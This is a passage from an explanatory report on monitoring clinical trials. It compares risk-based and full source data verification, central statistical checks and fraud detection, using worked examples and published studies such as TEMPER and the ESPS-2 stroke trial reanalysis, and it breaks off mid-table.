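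Starting with the first two volunteers is sensible because the monitor can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the rest. Checking every third volunteer after that lets her notice if standards slip. But the rule is predictable, so anyone at the site who knows it can work out whose records she will compare next and take more care with those. A random draw would avoid this with almost no extra effort.

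### Rules for checking more, or less

A small sample is easier to defend if the plan calls for a larger one when the checks go badly. The FDA recommends setting the triggers for this in advance. Otherwise, people who are short of time and money would have to decide whether a disappointing result justifies more work for them.

Brosteanu proposed an extra visit to a site when several of its patients had significant protocol deviations, when it reported significantly more or fewer serious adverse events than expected, or when someone suspected fraud. In very low-risk trials, where most sites would otherwise have no visit, missing forms and unanswered queries also justified one if reminders had failed. Most of these signals have to come from central monitoring, which can track key risk indicators for each site. Brosteanu warned that reducing on-site monitoring without strengthening central monitoring,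 training and support for sites "will not suffice".

Rules can also reduce SDV as a site proves reliable. *Hydroxyurea*, the protocol of a sickle cell trial called H-PRIME, starts with full SDV and reviews the amount for each site once its performance has been satisfactory for a sustained period. This costs more at the beginning than starting with a sample, but it gives the sponsor evidence about a site before relying on fewer checks there. The risk is that sites are never judged to have met this standard, and full SDV continues throughout the trial.

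### The German scheme of 2009

In 2009, Brosteanu and colleagues published a revised scheme that turns these choices into three risk classes. A trial's class depends on the risk of the treatment compared with standard care, on any other dangers to patients or results, and on how robust the trial is. A trial is robust if its main endpoint is reliable and easy to assess and its procedures are simple. European and US regulators both cited the scheme in their 2013 papers, and a randomised study later tested it against full SDV.

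- **K3, low risk.** The treatment is about as risky as standard care, there are no other risk indicators, and the procedures are robust.
- **K1, high risk.** The treatment is markedly riskier than standard care, or it is somewhat riskier and other risk indicators are present.
- **K2, intermediate risk.** This covers the trials in between, such as one that compares two familiar treatments but has an endpoint that is difficult to assess.

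In K2 trials, the monitor first visits a site after it has recruited one or two patients, and judges whether the site has "noticeable problems". In the randomised study, the trial's project manager had to confirm that judgement. The monitor repeats the assessment every year, so a site can move between the last two columns of the table.

| | K3 | K2, site without noticeable problems | K2, site with noticeable problems |
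|---|---|---|---|
| Opening visit | A meeting or detailed written instructions can replace it | Required | Required |
| Regular visits | One per site | Usually at least one a year | Usually at least three a year |
| Patient exists and gave consent | All patients recruited by the time of the visit | All patients | All patients |
| Other key data | At least 20% of patients recruited so far | At least 20% of patients | At least 50% of patients |
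| All remaining data | None | One patient per site | One patient per site |
| Extra visits | If central monitoring finds problems | If central monitoring finds problems | If central monitoring finds problems |

The monitor picks the one patient for complete verification from the site's random sample. The aim is to find systematic errors, such as a coordinator always entering a measurement in the wrong unit. One patient's records can reveal such an error, but they provide almost no information about how often the coordinator makes occasional mistakes.

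K1 has no column because the scheme changes little for high-risk trials. According to Brosteanu and colleagues, full SDV takes only slightly more work than the monitoring the scheme recommends for these trials. The savings come almost entirely from K2 and K3.

In K3, checking consent "for all patients" means checking those recruited by the time of the monitor's only regular visit to the site. If the site recruits ten more the following month, no regular visit will cover their consent forms. A sponsor could cover these later patients by having sites send in the three-layer form or by scheduling the visit late, but a late visit leaves more time for mistakes to accumulate.

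### A worked example

Suppose a trial has 30 sites, 20 patients at each, and 1,000 data items per patient. That makes 600 patients and 600,000 entries. The sponsor classes 40 items as key and verifies them for every patient. It verifies the other 960 items only for four randomly chosen patients at each site.

Monitors check 40 × 600 = 24,000 entries for the key items and 960 × 120 = 115,200 for the rest. Together these make 139,200 entries, or 23.2% of the total. About 83% of the checks are on items the sponsor has judged not to be critical, and they help show whether that judgement was right.

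The monitor's chance of finding a fault depends on how many patients it affects. If a coordinator at one site misreads the instructions for a non-key item and enters it wrongly for 10 of the 20 patients, the monitor misses the fault only if all four patients she checks come from the other 10. The probability of that is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17, or 4.3%, so she has a 95.7% chance of finding the fault. If the coordinator makes a single mistake for one patient, the monitor's chance of finding it is 4 in 20, or 20%. The next table gives these chances and those for a sample of 10 patients, assuming that she notices every error in the records she checks.

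| Patients affected, out of 20 | Chance of finding the fault with 4 patients | Chance with 10 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 36.8% | 76.3% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 95.7% | Over 99.9% |

So the plan is good at finding repeated errors but often misses isolated slips. For non-key items this is usually the right priority, since a repeated error can bias a whole site's data. But a clean result from four patients doesn't rule out a repeated error. If the error affects 5 of the 20 patients, the monitor will miss it more than a quarter of the time.

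Suppose the plan requires monitors to extend the sample from 4 to 10 patients wherever they find a systematic fault, and they find one at five sites. The extra work is 6 patients × 960 items × 5 sites, or 28,800 entries, which raises the total to 28% of the data. The sponsor needs money and staff in reserve for this, or the rule won't be followed.

The German scheme would require much less checking. If the trial falls into K2, no site has noticeable problems, and three of the 40 key items record that the patient exists and gave consent, monitors would check those three for all 600 patients (1,800 entries), the other 37 for four patients per site (4,440), and the remaining 960 items for one patient per site (28,800). The total is 35,040 entries, or 5.8% of all entries. The chance of finding the misread instruction at one site would fall from 95.7% to 50%, because monitors would check that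 item for only one patient there. If five sites had misread it in the same way, the chance of finding it at one or more of them would be 96.9%. The scheme is therefore much better at detecting faults in the protocol or training, which tend to recur across sites, than at detecting one coordinator's misunderstanding.

Better design would change these figures with less effort than clever sampling. If the sponsor deleted 200 non-key items that no analysis needed, its original plan would involve 24,000 fewer checks, which is as many as it takes to verify all the key items for every participant. The sites would also have 120,000 fewer entries to make.

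### When the risk assessment is wrong

All these plans depend on the sponsor choosing the right 40 items. Suppose it left potassium off the list because it considered it a routine blood test, and the new drug turns out to lower potassium dangerously in some patients. The sponsor now needs accurate potassium results from everyone, but its monitors have verified them for only 120 of the 600 patients. Under full SDV, monitors would have checked the rest without anyone having to foresee the problem. This is the best argument for full SDV, although it would not have helped if the sponsor had never measured potassium.

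There is evidence that risk assessments misjudge where faults will occur. In *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017) examined 43 studies that a Basel hospital's trials unit had monitored using a version of the German risk classes. Monitors had recorded 2,961 findings on 214 visits. High-risk studies tended to have fewer findings than the others, as did studies with electronic databases and sites with experienced staff. Under the unit's scheme, staff experience and the type of database could affect the length of a visit, but not a study's risk class or number of visits. Von Niederhäusern and colleagues concluded that the scheme underrepresented the factors most associated with findings.

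This does not mean that the unit should have watched dangerous trials less closely, because the classes mainly reflect how much harm a trial could do, while the number of findings reflects how often staff made mistakes. A dangerous trial may also attract more careful staff. About 95% of the findings concerned administration or patients' rights, many of them missing paperwork or wrongly dated consent forms, and only 1.1% concerned patient safety. The comparison was also rough, since it included only nine high-risk studies and the researchers judged the patterns by looking at graphs. The Basel data do suggest that a single risk class is a poor guide to how likely mistakes are, and that sponsors should rate sites separately from the trial.

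The German team also underestimated how common major faults would be. When they planned their randomised study, they expected auditors to find them in 5 to 10% of patients, but even the trial with the fewest had them in 18%. In its *Risk Based Monitoring Toolbox*, ECRIN, a European network that supports clinical research, lists a reproducibility study on 53 trial protocols as the validation of the German scale. Reproducibility matters because a class that depends on who fills in the questionnaire is of little use, but assessors can agree with one another and still be wrong about where the errors will be.

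The random part of the plan offers some protection because it includes items that the sponsor considered unimportant. A sample of four patients would probably reveal that half the potassium results at a site were in the wrong unit, but it would probably miss one patient's mistyped result, which might be the one that mattered. K3 lacks this protection because monitors verify no data outside the key list. A trial that the sponsor has wrongly classed as low risk therefore loses the check most likely to expose the mistake, unless central monitoring prompts an extra visit.

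The other safeguard is to revisit the risk assessment throughout the trial, as the FDA advises. Its reasons for revising the monitoring plan include a protocol change, a new definition of a significant deviation and a newly discovered risk. In the potassium example, revising the list only for future patients would leave 480 existing patients with unverified results, so the monitors would have to check those too. Checking one item per patient involves little reading, but it may require a visit to every site.

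Reassessment also needs new information, and a plan with few visits produces less of it. Von Niederhäusern and colleagues interviewed three monitors in Basel, who saw advantages in the risk-based approach but feared that they visited sites too rarely to notice systematic errors. The researchers recommended adding centralised data checks, which can cover every site between visits.

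## Checking all sites from the centre

Central monitoring can cover every site between visits because it uses data the sponsor already has, including the entries in the trial database and the record of when each site made or changed them. Sponsors have three main tools for this. Automatic checks look for entries that are impossible or contradict one another. Key risk indicators track a few measures at each site, such as its rate of serious adverse events, and prompt action when one passes a threshold. Central statistical monitoring tests whether a site's data differ from other sites' data by more than chance would explain. Because none of these tools involves checking patients' notes, they can find only faults that are detectable in the data a site has sent.

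### Automatic range and consistency checks

A range check flags any value outside set limits. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists range checks among the safeguards that a trial's protocol should describe. A consistency check compares two entries for the same patient, and can catch a dose recorded after the patient stopped treatment. In the British cancer trial where monitors missed three patients whose scans were too old, subtracting one date from another would have found all three.

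The limits are hard to set. Suppose the software in the imaginary blood-pressure trial queries every systolic reading above 180, and 2% of the trial's 6,000 readings really are that high. Sites would receive 120 queries about correct entries, and some coordinators might change those entries in response. Raising the limit to 220 would avoid most of those queries, but a reading of 148 mistyped as 184 would pass. Comparing each reading with the patient's last one works better. The software would then query a jump from 146 to 184 and ignore a patient whose pressure is always around 184.

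Sites also lose patience when the sponsor asks about the same value twice. *Flexible outlier detection in multicenter clinical trials* (Rigdon, Saldana and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that flags a value as a potential outlier only if it is extreme compared with other patients' values, falls outside the range check and has not already been verified by the site. A later step uses machine learning to look for unusual combinations of values.

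These checks are inexpensive and can run on every entry, but they miss faults that produce plausible values. For example, if a nurse records a blood pressure of 130 over 80 for every patient, every entry passes.

### Key risk indicators and tolerance limits

A key risk indicator summarises one aspect of a site's work as a number. The three cancer trials that Stenning and colleagues studied used such indicators, called triggers, to choose which sites to visit. The table gives examples.

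| Indicator | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|
| Forms returned | Under 80% of expected forms received, and more than 20 outstanding |
| Missing or queried data | More than 5% of data items |
| Slow answers to queries | More than half of missing or queried items outstanding for over three months |
| Serious adverse events | A rate well above or below the trial's average |
| Withdrawals | More than 20% of the site's patients |
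| Recruitment | More than 30 patients |
| General concern | The trial team's own judgement, for example after a worrying phone call |

Every few months, the trial teams added up the triggers at each site and usually visited the sites with the highest totals. They also changed thresholds during the trials. For example, one team required more complete data before an interim analysis.

Most thresholds are a matter of judgement. *A key risk indicator approach to central statistical monitoring* describes flagging sites whose rate of serious adverse events was less than half the median across sites, a cut-off it calls arbitrary. It also describes estimating the length of patients' visits from how long staff kept the electronic form open. A very short time might mean that the nurse had skipped something, or that she had made notes on paper and typed them in later.

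Applying a fixed threshold to sites of all sizes causes false alarms at small ones. Suppose patients in the blood-pressure trial average 0.2 serious adverse events each, and the sponsor flags any site that reports less than half that rate. A site with ten patients should report about two events, but if events occur independently, it has a 13.5% chance of reporting none and being flagged. A site with 50 patients should report about ten, and it has only a 2.9% chance of reporting fewer than five.

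Tolerance limits, which the European Medicines Agency proposed in 2013 for matters such as the timing of blood samples, can also apply to the trial as a whole. *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring*, which describes the approach of a non-commercial trials unit, calls the equivalent an "acceptability threshold" and gives missing data on the primary outcome as an example. Suppose the blood-pressure trial, with 20 patients at each of 30 sites, can tolerate losing the final readings of 5% of patients. If one site loses six of its 20 readings and the others lose none, that site needs attention, but the trial is well within its limit. If every site loses two, no site looks unusual, but the trial has lost 10% of its final readings. The sponsor needs limits for individual sites and for the whole trial because comparing sites cannot reveal a fault they all share.

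Key risk indicators also work only if someone has anticipated the problem, and a good result can be misleading. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia* reports on an observational study whose organisers considered invented data their greatest quality risk. It treats few queries and few missing entries as warning signs. In the cancer trials, the same numbers would have made a site look well run, even though someone inventing patients has no reason to leave gaps.

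### Central statistical monitoring

Central statistical monitoring doesn't require the sponsor to decide in advance which measures matter. *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials* (Venet, Doffagne and colleagues, 2012) starts from the fact that every site follows the same protocol and fills in the same form, so data from different sites should look broadly alike. Any variable, even one that nobody considers critical, may therefore reveal a problem. The method has four steps.

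1. For each variable, compare one site's data with the data from all the other sites. Separate tests cover the average, the spread between patients, the variation within each patient over time, the share of missing values, the number of events, the days of the week on which visits took place, and the correlations between variables.
2. Record the p-value from each test, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the site were really no different from the rest. Repeat this for every site, to produce a table with one row per site and one column per test.
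3. Combine the p-values in each row to give one result per site.
4. Rank the sites and investigate the most extreme, starting with the tests that made them stand out.

For the third step, Venet and colleagues used principal component analysis, a technique that condenses the many columns into two so that each site becomes a point on a graph. Ordinary sites cluster around the centre and unusual ones lie further out. A later version produces a single score. Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, give a simplified formula for it, a weighted geometric mean of the p-values:

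G = exp[(w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + wₙ ln pₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)]

Here p₁ to pₙ are the site's p-values and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) describes software that gives less weight to highly correlated tests, so that it does not count the same oddity several times. The software then uses repeated resampling to estimate how often chance alone would produce a mean this low. That estimate is the overall p-value, P, and the site's "data inconsistency score" is −log₁₀ P. A P of 0.05 gives a score of 1.3, and a P of 0.0001 gives 4.

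The next table applies the method to three sites in the blood-pressure trial, using four equally weighted tests. Treating the tests as independent allows a standard formula (Fisher's method) to replace the resampling.

| p-value or result | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0005 |
| Variation within patients | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.60 |
| Last digits of readings | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.45 |
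| Rate of adverse events | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Geometric mean | 0.44 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Overall p-value | 0.59 | 0.000001 | 0.0017 |
| Score | 0.2 | 6.0 | 2.8 |

Site A is unremarkable. Site B has a normal average, but its patients' readings barely change from visit to visit, certain final digits are too common, and the rate of adverse events is unusual. Someone may have invented the readings, or a nurse may be rounding them and copying old values forward. Site C differs from the other sites in its patients' blood pressure and rate of adverse events, but its readings vary normally. A clinic that treats mainly elderly people could honestly report data like this. The score shows that B and C are unusual but not why, so someone has to look at the individual statistical tests and then ask the site.

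### False alarms, small sites and real differences

Running so many tests produces false alarms. De Viron and colleagues reanalysed the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, a trial of aspirin and dipyridamole in people who had recently had a stroke or mini-stroke. They ran 838 tests for each of 60 sites, or 50,280 in all. If every site had been sound and each test had used the usual threshold of 0.05, about 2,500 results would have looked significant by chance.

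Combining the tests into one score per site reduces this problem but does not remove it. About three of 60 sites should exceed a threshold of 1.3 by chance, and the reanalysis flagged five. Three of those scored between 1.46 and 1.55 and may well have been false alarms, because they did not always stand out when the researchers repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the database. The other two scored 5.0 and 4.14 and stood out in every analysis that used more than a quarter of the data.

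People have to sort the false alarms from the real problems. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality*, an analysis of 1,111 sites in 159 trials, describes a system that typically examines a trial's data at regular intervals, such as monthly. When a site's result on a test crosses a threshold (a p-value below 0.05, for example), the software creates a signal, and the study team either closes it or investigates further. A sponsor therefore has to budget for staff to review the signals as well as for the software.

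Small sites cause the opposite problem. In the earlier example, a site with ten patients had a 13.5% chance of reporting no serious adverse events. A key risk indicator would flag the site if it reported none, but a statistical test would not, because the result would not be significant. The test avoids a false alarm, but it would also miss a site where staff were failing to report events. Venet and colleagues warn that statistical monitoring may miss serious problems in trials with many small sites, and early in any trial, when there are few data but the sponsor would have the most time to fix them.

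Real differences between patients can look like errors. In the stroke trial, the 113 patients at the site with the highest score were older and sicker than those elsewhere, which explained all the site's discrepancies. Similarly, body weight will differ between Asian and North American sites even when the data are correct. De Viron and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which estimate how much sites normally differ and treat only larger differences as unusual. This reduces false alarms, but a site with genuine data still had the highest score.

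Shared faults are harder to detect because the comparison group has them too. If every cuff in the blood-pressure trial were too small, for example, no site would stand out. Venet and colleagues describe a trial in which several sites in one country had unusual averages for the same variable. Inspectors found that these sites all used equipment from one badly calibrated batch. No site had a very small p-value, because its results resembled those of the other sites with the same equipment. The clue to the fault was that so many of the outliers came from one country. De Viron and colleagues caution that the method may miss a fault that affects more than 20% of the data.

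### Why invented records can pass SDV

*The role of biostatistics in the prevention, detection and treatment of fraud in clinical trials* distinguishes fabrication (making up data) from falsification (changing data). It calls extensive monitoring with up to 100% verification the "brute force" approach to finding either. But if staff at a site invent a reading and enter it in both the patient's notes and the case report form, comparing the two will not reveal the fabrication, whether monitors check every patient or every fifth one.

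It is difficult to invent hundreds of readings that vary and relate to one another as real ones do, though inventing one plausible reading is easy. In an eye-disease trial described by Venet and colleagues, one patient's blood pressure was 130 over 80 at six visits in a row and 120 over 80 at the next three, and the breathing rate was 16 breaths a minute at all nine. Each value was plausible, but real readings fluctuate. People who invent data also tend to choose digits unevenly and to forget practical constraints, such as the clinic being closed on Sundays. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs to look for such signs, including visits on holidays and values too close to the average or too far from it.

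Falsified data can show up in the distribution of values. A psychiatric trial admitted only patients who scored below 20 on a symptom scale. Its designers expected about half of the candidates to qualify, but two-thirds did. Scores taken just before patients joined were lower than those taken at the start of the screening period, and Venet and colleagues interpreted this as a tendency to report scores that made patients eligible. SDV could confirm that each score matched the notes, but it could not show whether the doctor had lowered a patient's score from 21 to 19. Simpler eligibility rules would give staff fewer reasons to alter scores, and collecting less data would leave them fewer missing values to make up.

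### The stroke trial

The best-known fraud that central checks helped to expose was in the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, at a site that enrolled 438 of the trial's 7,040 patients. Tudur Smith and colleagues credit central methods with exposing it, but their short account leaves out some complications. Most of the 438 were real patients with the disease, but they never received the trial's drugs. The steering committee first doubted the site because of serious inconsistencies in its case report forms. According to the trial group's account, which Venet and colleagues quote, neither "intensive monitoring" nor an external audit could establish guilt or innocence.

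The proof finally came from blood samples, in which drug levels were very different from those at other sites and incompatible with the prescribed doses. Tests of blood proteins then indicated that all the site's samples were mixtures of blood from a few people. The site had supplied the samples but could not control the laboratory's results. A court eventually convicted the investigator.

De Viron and colleagues tested whether statistical monitoring would have found the site sooner. The analyst knew that the trial contained fraud but not where it was or what form it took. The fraudulent site ranked second of 60, behind the one with older patients. It had reported no adverse events except serious ones, its patients were unusually good at taking their tablets, and their pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little. The method would have flagged the site using only the data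 available on 7 May 1991, 13 months before the trial team began its own detailed statistical assessment.

This is good evidence that the method can work, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers used a finished, cleaned database, whereas data in a running trial contain many ordinary mistakes that could hide the pattern. The site was also exceptionally large, with 205 patients by May 1991. Six months earlier, when it had 163, its score was still below the threshold. A site that invented data for only 20 patients would probably have been much harder to find. Several of the researchers also worked for CluePoints, which sells statistical monitoring software.

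The case also shows how slowly a warning can lead to action. The team's suspicions led to the statistical assessment in June 1992, but the audit did not follow until January 1993, and the review of blood samples that confirmed the fraud took until June. At least 47 of the site's patients enrolled after 7 December 1992, when the trial team had already had serious doubts for six months. A sponsor can pause enrolment while it investigates, even without proof of fraud, and a monitoring plan can set the conditions for a pause in advance. The delay is still understandable, since nobody had proved anything and an accusation of fraud can end a career. Fortunately, excluding the site did not materially change the trial's results.

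### Tests on other trials with known fraud

One success in a trial already known to contain fraud gives little idea of how often such methods fail. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, reviewed 30 reports on ways of using central data to identify sites that need attention. Some of the studies used real cases of fraud. In others, doctors helped researchers invent data to plant among genuine records.

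The results varied widely. One method found only one of three sites with planted data and wrongly flagged one of 19 sites with genuine data. Another found six of seven sites with invented data in its best test. But even in the test where its flags were most often correct, only three of the 11 sites it flagged had invented data.

In *Central statistical monitoring* (2013), Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues built several risk scores using a trial in which nine of 109 sites had fabricated data, an unusually large set of real cases. According to Cragg and colleagues, three of the scores could identify over 80% of the fabricating sites while clearing over 80% of the honest ones. In a second trial, with no known fabrication, one of the scores wrongly flagged only two of 180 sites. The first trial's result probably overstates the scores' accuracy somewhat, because the researchers tested them on the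 same data they had used to build them. Both tests excluded sites with fewer than 20 patients.

Even a check with 80% accuracy produces many false alarms when fraud is rare. In the trial with nine fabricating sites, it would find about seven of them and wrongly flag 20 of the 100 honest ones. If only one site in 100 fabricated data, it would raise about 25 false alarms for every fabricating site it found. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more fraud.

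Cragg and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 reports assessed how well a method worked, but nine of those 21 gave no information about whether the sites it flagged had problems. They concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough for wider use in choosing which sites to visit. The stroke-trial reanalysis appeared later, but it adds only one fraudulent site to the evidence. Cragg and colleagues also questioned the emphasis on fraud, because poor training and badly calibrated equipment are more common. For a sponsor that wants to save money on visits, knowing whether unflagged sites can safely go unvisited matters at least as much as knowing whether flagged sites have problems.

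### Judging central checks with hindsight

The optimistic estimate of how much central checks can find comes from a 2012 review by Bakobaki and colleagues of monitors' findings from site visits in a large HIV trial in Africa. According to a summary by Venet and colleagues, 76 of the 268 findings (28%) also appeared in the central database. Central checks could have found another 179 (67%) if the trial had had them, and only 13 (5%) needed a visit. This appears to be the review that the FDA cited in 2013 when it encouraged more central monitoring.

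Only the first figure, 28%, describes what was in the database. The second, 67%, is a judgement, made with hindsight, about checks that did not exist. In a running trial, staff would have to choose the checks beforehand, run them at every site and follow up all the false alarms, which the review could not count. People often add the two figures and say that central monitoring could detect 95% of findings. That total is best read as an upper estimate of the share of the monitors' findings that central checks might have made instead. It does not include anything the monitors missed.

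### TEMPER

A fairer test is to use central monitoring to predict which sites have problems, then check the predictions by visiting both the flagged sites and the unflagged ones. Stenning and colleagues did this in TEMPER, a study of three British cancer trials, each with more than 100 sites. The trial teams would normally visit fewer than 10% of their sites in a year, so the choice of sites mattered.

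Between 2013 and 2016, the trial teams used their triggers to select 42 sites for a visit. Some had lower scores, and the teams said they would not normally have had the resources to visit them at that point. An algorithm then paired each selected site with one that had a similar number of patients and had been recruiting for a similar time, but whose trigger score was as different as possible. The selected sites had an average score of 4.0, and their matches 0.8. Monitors aimed to visit both sites in a pair within four weeks of each other and to make the same checks, including SDV for a typical sample of four patients. Reviewers then checked the grading of all the serious findings without knowing which sites had been flagged.

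The main outcome was the proportion of sites with at least one major or critical finding that neither central monitoring nor an earlier visit had revealed. The researchers expected such a finding at about 70% of flagged sites and 40% of unflagged ones.

| Findings counted | Flagged sites | Unflagged sites | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major and critical | 37 of 42 (88.1%) | 34 of 42 (81.0%) | 7.1 (−8.3 to 22.5) |
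| Without re-consent | 36 of 42 (85.7%) | 25 of 42 (59.5%) | 26.2 (8.0 to 44.4) |
| Without any consent findings | 29 of 42 (69.0%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 23.8 (3.3 to 44.4) |
| Critical only | 15 of 42 (36%) | 8 of 42 (19%) | 17 (−2 to 35) |

The triggers were of little use on the main measure. A sponsor that visited only flagged sites would have found serious problems at most of them, but it would have found nearly as many by visiting the unflagged sites instead. In their later review, Cragg and colleagues calculated that the triggers had flagged 52% of the visited sites that had a serious finding and had correctly left unflagged 62% of those that did not. Half the visited sites were flagged by design, so flagging sites at random would have scored about 50% on both measures. The test also favoured the triggers, because the algorithm was designed to find pairs of sites with very different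 trigger scores.

Part of the explanation is that four out of five unflagged sites had at least one serious finding, which left little room for flagged sites to do worse on a measure that records only whether a site had any. The number of findings differed more, with a median of three at flagged sites and one at unflagged sites, but the counts varied so much that this difference could also have been due to chance.

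The second comparison leaves out re-consent, asking patients to sign again when the information about a trial changes. An independent committee recommended this comparison before the first analysis because the changes were typically minor updates about side effects, which a letter could have explained. Without re-consent findings, the triggers did distinguish between sites. By following the triggers, monitors would have found 36 sites with serious problems, 44% more than the 25 they would have found with the same number of visits to the matched sites. This supports using triggers to decide which sites to visit first, but not skipping the others, because almost 60% of the unflagged sites still had a serious finding.

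Triggers based on late forms and unanswered queries have no obvious connection to whether a nurse asked patients to sign a new consent form, which may be why including re-consent findings hid the difference between the groups. A sponsor that cares about re-consent needs to track it directly. The difference was similar when all consent findings were left out, so the result does not depend on re-consent alone. Critical findings were about twice as common at flagged sites, which is encouraging, but the confidence interval is compatible with no difference.

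The monitors knew which sites the triggers had flagged, and more staff attended those visits, both of which could have exaggerated the difference. They also checked more consent forms at flagged sites (a median of 44, against 35), but this cannot explain why the difference grew when the researchers left consent out. TEMPER tested only the triggers these trials already used, not central statistical monitoring.

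Only three triggers were even modestly associated with findings: slow answers to queries, protocol deviations and the team's general concern. High recruitment and late forms, both common reasons for a visit, did not clearly predict findings. Staffing may be more informative. Sites where the research nurse had fewer responsibilities in the trial were more likely to have serious findings, and Stenning and colleagues suggest that it is important to have a capable nurse who can take on much of the work. Staff experience also appeared to matter in the Basel data.

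### What central checks still missed

In a follow-up paper, *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* (2020), Cragg, Hurley and colleagues reviewed all 312 major and critical findings from TEMPER's 94 visits (the 84 paired visits and ten extra visits to sites with high recruitment). They proposed 56 central checks or changes of procedure and asked trial staff whether each was feasible. They concluded that 304 findings (97%) were centrally detectable, 260 (83%) were preventable, and six were neither.

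As in Bakobaki's review, the researchers knew what they were looking for, so this result can be consistent with central monitoring's earlier failure to identify the sites where these problems occurred. They call the result a best case and point out that the faults happened even though the trials already used some of the proposed processes to some degree. Running all the checks together would take a lot of work, and a different trial might have different faults. Only 19% of the people they approached answered the survey, and most respondents worked at or with the researchers' own institute.

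The follow-up is more useful for identifying improvements. Site logs showing which patients had signed the updated consent forms could have addressed 163 findings, over half the total. Checking consent forms centrally before patients joined could have addressed another 62. By 2018, several trials at the same institute had started these central checks. Staff looked at a copy of each form and then securely destroyed the copy, which was simpler than using the three-layer form proposed in Germany. Emergency medicine trials may not have time for such a check.

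The six remaining findings were all graded major, and all came from comparing forms with patients' notes. Two sites misreported which other medicines a patient was taking. One site graded a life-threatening adverse event as moderate, and another did not report that a patient had stayed longer in hospital because of an adverse event. In the other two cases, the form included a specific question about whether the patient had had a particular kind of serious event, and the sites wrongly answered no. The entries were complete and plausible, so only someone reading the patients' notes could have known they were wrong.

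## What full verification finds and whether it changes results

In full SDV, monitors check every patient's records for errors like TEMPER's last six. Whether that is worth the expense depends on how often they find something to correct and whether the corrections change a trial's conclusions. Researchers have counted corrections across more than a thousand trials. There is less evidence on whether corrections change conclusions, because testing this requires analysing the same trial with and without them, and few teams have had both datasets.

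### How many entries monitors correct

The largest count is by Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*. Using records held by Medidata, which sells software for running trials, they selected 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. Each trial had SDV of at least 30% of its data, and they counted only entries that monitors had verified at least once. Sites had changed 3.7% of entries after first typing them in. Automatic queries prompted changes to 1.4% of entries, SDV to 1.1% (a median across trials), and data managers, medical reviewers and statisticians to the remaining 1.2%.

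The records showed when a site changed an entry but not always why, so the researchers inferred the cause from the timing. They credited SDV with any change made while a monitor's SDV query was open. Many monitors leave handwritten notes instead of raising a query, so the researchers also credited SDV with changes made within a set period after the monitor verified that patient's visit, unless another query could explain them. This method would credit SDV if a coordinator noticed her own mistake the day after the monitor left, but not if she corrected her forms the day before the monitor arrived. It also could not distinguish SDV from source data review, or corrections to critical data from corrections to trivial data.

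In a trial with 600 patients and 1,000 data entries per patient, 1.1% would be 6,600 corrections, or 11 per patient. The median was higher in cancer trials (2.7%) and lower in pharmacokinetic trials (0.5%), which measure how the body absorbs and clears a drug. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* (Saad and Buyse, 2020) reports that 1.1% of all data changed "as a result of" SDV, a firmer causal claim than the timing method supports.

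Seven of the count's ten authors worked for drug companies and the other three for Medidata. The work was part of a project by TransCelerate BioPharma, an industry body that had already published a paper in favour of risk-based monitoring. Drug companies stand to save money by doing less SDV, yet the authors declared no conflicts of interest. These ties call for more caution about the paper's interpretation than about its counts. The researchers concluded that SDV has a "negligible" impact on data quality, but they did not test whether the corrections changed any trial's results.

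They also collected 1,376 major or critical findings from eight companies' internal audits. Only 11% concerned SDV, while 39% concerned source data review. The researchers took this as a reason to move monitors' time from SDV to review. But auditors see only the faults that remain after monitoring. If the companies' monitors were already verifying most entries, they would have removed many copying errors before the auditors arrived. Auditors would therefore find few copying errors whether SDV worked well or was unnecessary.

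### Events that never reached the form

Counts of corrected entries also miss most of the benefit of finding omissions, because an event that was never entered has no entry to correct. Sheetz and colleagues looked at omitted events separately. In the median trial, sites entered 7.5% of all adverse events within a day after a monitor verified the relevant visit, and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%.

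Some of these events would have reached the database anyway, because a laboratory result may have arrived late or the doctor may have needed time to decide whether a symptom counted. Monitors may also have found events that were not entered on the form until more than a week after the visit, so the true figures could be lower or higher. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the word "negligible". In a trial with 1,000 recorded adverse events, roughly 75 to 118 may have been recorded because a monitor visited. The researchers accept that monitors found some events that no one else would have, and suggest using risk indicators to identify sites that report too few. That would help more at large sites than at small ones, where a low count is often due to chance.

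In the British cancer trial that Tudur Smith and colleagues studied, SDV added 36 serious adverse events for 33 patients. But the original database contained 29 events, in 20 other patients, that were missing from the verified data. The two databases recorded events differently, and the researchers could not find out why they disagreed, so we cannot assume that every difference was an error that SDV corrected.

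### One trial with two sets of results

The same trial already had a complete original database when the team decided, after recruitment had closed, to carry out SDV. They put the verified data into a separate database. Monitors checked every patient but only the items the team considered important, so the "100% SDV" in the paper is narrower than full SDV. The researchers then ran the same analyses on both databases, ignoring anything that happened after a common cut-off date. For survival, they also used the national register of deaths.

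The table reports hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events such as deaths occur in two groups, and odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome. In this paper, ratios above 1 favour the experimental treatment.

| Result | Original database | After SDV | Death register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 469 | 498 | 499 |
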